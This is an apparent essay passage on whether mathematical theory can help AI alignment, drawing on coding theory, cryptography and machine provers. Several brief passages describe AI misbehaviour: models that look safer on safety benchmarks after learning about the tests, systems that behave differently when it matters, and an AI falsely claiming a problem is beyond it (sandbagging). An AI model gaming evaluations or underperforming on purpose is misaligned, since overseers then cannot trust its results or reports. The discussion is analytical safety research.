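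### Theorists and deadlines

Aaronson, who had worked on quantum computing for most of his career, joined OpenAI for two years in 2022. He now has a grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin, and invites alignment researchers to bring it their mathematical problems. He says that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do about alignment, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help.

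Others are training more people to join. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course that covers provable guarantees for neural networks and models of power-seeking. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* come from a full-time, month-long course that runs every second month for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

Skilled people can still choose the wrong problems. UK AISI warns that because it is hard to tell which problems are most important, researchers drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. Coding theorists did this when they focused on minimum distance, but they could compare their codes with Shannon's limit to see how far they had to go. Alignment researchers have no comparable numerical benchmark.

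Alignment researchers may also have much less time. It took 45 years to get from Shannon's paper to turbo codes, while Carlsmith thinks people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if it would be better to wait. Shannon's limit also stayed the same throughout those 45 years, whereas AI systems keep changing, so Barak tells his students to ask of every safety method whether it will work better or worse as the systems grow.

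Commercial pressure can also keep a finished method out of use. OpenAI never adopted Aaronson's method for watermarking text, partly because it feared that customers would switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind now uses a very similar method in its Gemini models but restricts access to the detector, so teachers who want to check essays mostly can't use it.

### Testing instead of proving

Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. Researchers have learned how to train models with human feedback, provoke bad behaviour and examine what happens inside a network, mostly by trial and error. AI systems' abilities improved in much the same way, while theory lagged behind. Barak, although a theorist, emphasizes measurement in his course because people have repeatedly improved AI systems once they could measure what they wanted.

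Examples from the older fields support this view. Berrou and Glavieux demonstrated turbo codes before anyone could explain why they worked so well, and engineers solve satisfiability problems without a guarantee of success. If a formal statement of alignment takes decades, people who test and correct actual systems will have done most of the useful work by then.

The main reply is that safety differs from performance. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and others told him that, for safety, "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough. A method may pass every test and still fail on a system capable enough to behave differently when it matters. Großmann cites some evidence for this concern. Models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

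UK AISI aims for something between testing and a complete proof. It wants asymptotic theorems showing that a training method will produce a system with some property given enough data, time and computing power, and experiments to test whether the method does so in practice. Shannon's theorem was also asymptotic, and engineers measured how well particular codes worked.

Measurement also needs definitions. Barak's questions for his course include how to define "scheming" and "reward hacking" precisely. A benchmark is an exact statement of a problem, and it can fit the aim as badly as the distance rule did. But empirical researchers can replace a bad benchmark within weeks, whereas theorists may spend years on a bad definition.

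### Handing problems to machine provers

AI systems have become very good at problems with exact statements. Their work is easy to check because of a definition of proof from about a century ago, which Nesterov (2026) gives in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check the list without interpreting the statements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call mathematics an exceptional case because this test of success can match exactly what people want.

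People can now try the same approach on precisely stated parts of alignment. For example, the Alignment Project asks whether Bob's part in prover-estimator debate needs an exponential-time algorithm, and wants a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture. Until recently, progress on such questions depended on a specialist taking an interest. Aaronson reports an example of how people and AI might divide the work. An AI model produced the main ideas for a new algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, a problem open for decades. Three computer scientists checked and simplified the result, then published it.

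If proofs become easy to produce, finding good statements to prove will matter more because it will be a larger share of the remaining work. Aaronson recounts that Dana Moshkovitz, whose long-standing problem OpenAI's model had just solved, wrote that mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out. Many people in alignment have informal ideas, but few of those ideas are precise enough to give to a prover.

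A wrong problem statement also does more harm when proofs come quickly. People who spend years on a problem have time to notice that it doesn't capture what they care about. Critics of the distance rule needed only a few years to find its main flaws, but even that could be too slow if an AI system can prove a theorem in an afternoon and a company can cite it as evidence of safety the next day. Checking the proof by computer would show that it is correct, but not that the theorem is about the right thing. If the proof is as hard to read as OpenAI's recent ones, people may also struggle to see which assumptions it depends on.

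On the other hand, machine provers can reveal bad statements quickly. In an early version of ARC's matching sampling principle, the explanation could simply contain the answer. A prover might find such a loophole within hours, and researchers could then repair the statement before building on it. This works only if researchers treat an unexpectedly easy proof as a warning.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, hopes that AI systems will do the research themselves. He argues that Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and work unsupervised for weeks without causing trouble, before AI systems became able to act freely in the wider world. People might then use such systems for safety research while they are still manageable. A commenter replied that this depends on whether a solution exists, since lasting control of a superintelligence may be much harder than proving P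 ≠ NP, or impossible.

The analogy is also weak because the Riemann hypothesis had an agreed statement before Claude proved it. Without an agreed statement of the alignment problem, people would have to judge whether an AI system's proposed solution was good, and they might be relying on the same system for advice. Snider also notes that if Claude had falsely said the problem was beyond it, Alpöge probably wouldn't have noticed. A proof checker that catches wrong proofs still can't detect that a system has stopped trying to find one.

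### Famous cases are not a fair sample

Aaronson told a sceptical reader that theoretical computer science has been central to progress often enough, as in cryptography, to be worth trying on alignment. But people remember cryptography because its definitions worked. Nobody keeps a list of exact definitions that failed to catch on, so we can't tell from the famous cases how often such attempts succeed.

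The fairness conditions and the distance rule reduce this bias only slightly, since they too became famous enough for people to criticize. Hindsight also affects how we compare them with the successes. It is easy to say now that Dalenius's goal contained a part nobody needed, but it might have been hard before Dwork's proof. Other subjects, including functional analysis and modern AI, grew without an agreed central problem. Aaronson's conclusion still stands, because a small chance of a foundation like cryptography's could justify the work of a few research groups, but we would need better evidence to justify waiting for such a foundation.

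Hilbert's list is a somewhat fairer sample, because he published it before anyone knew which problems would be fruitful. Some led to whole theories, one had a quick solution, and at least one was hardly a problem at all. Alignment researchers are now making similar lists. In 2025 Kumar asked colleagues for problems to present at a conference on alignment theory (*contributing to an open problems list*), and ARC was among the contributors. If researchers keep these lists and the Alignment Project's, including the entries that lead nowhere, they can eventually count how many of the problems were worth stating.
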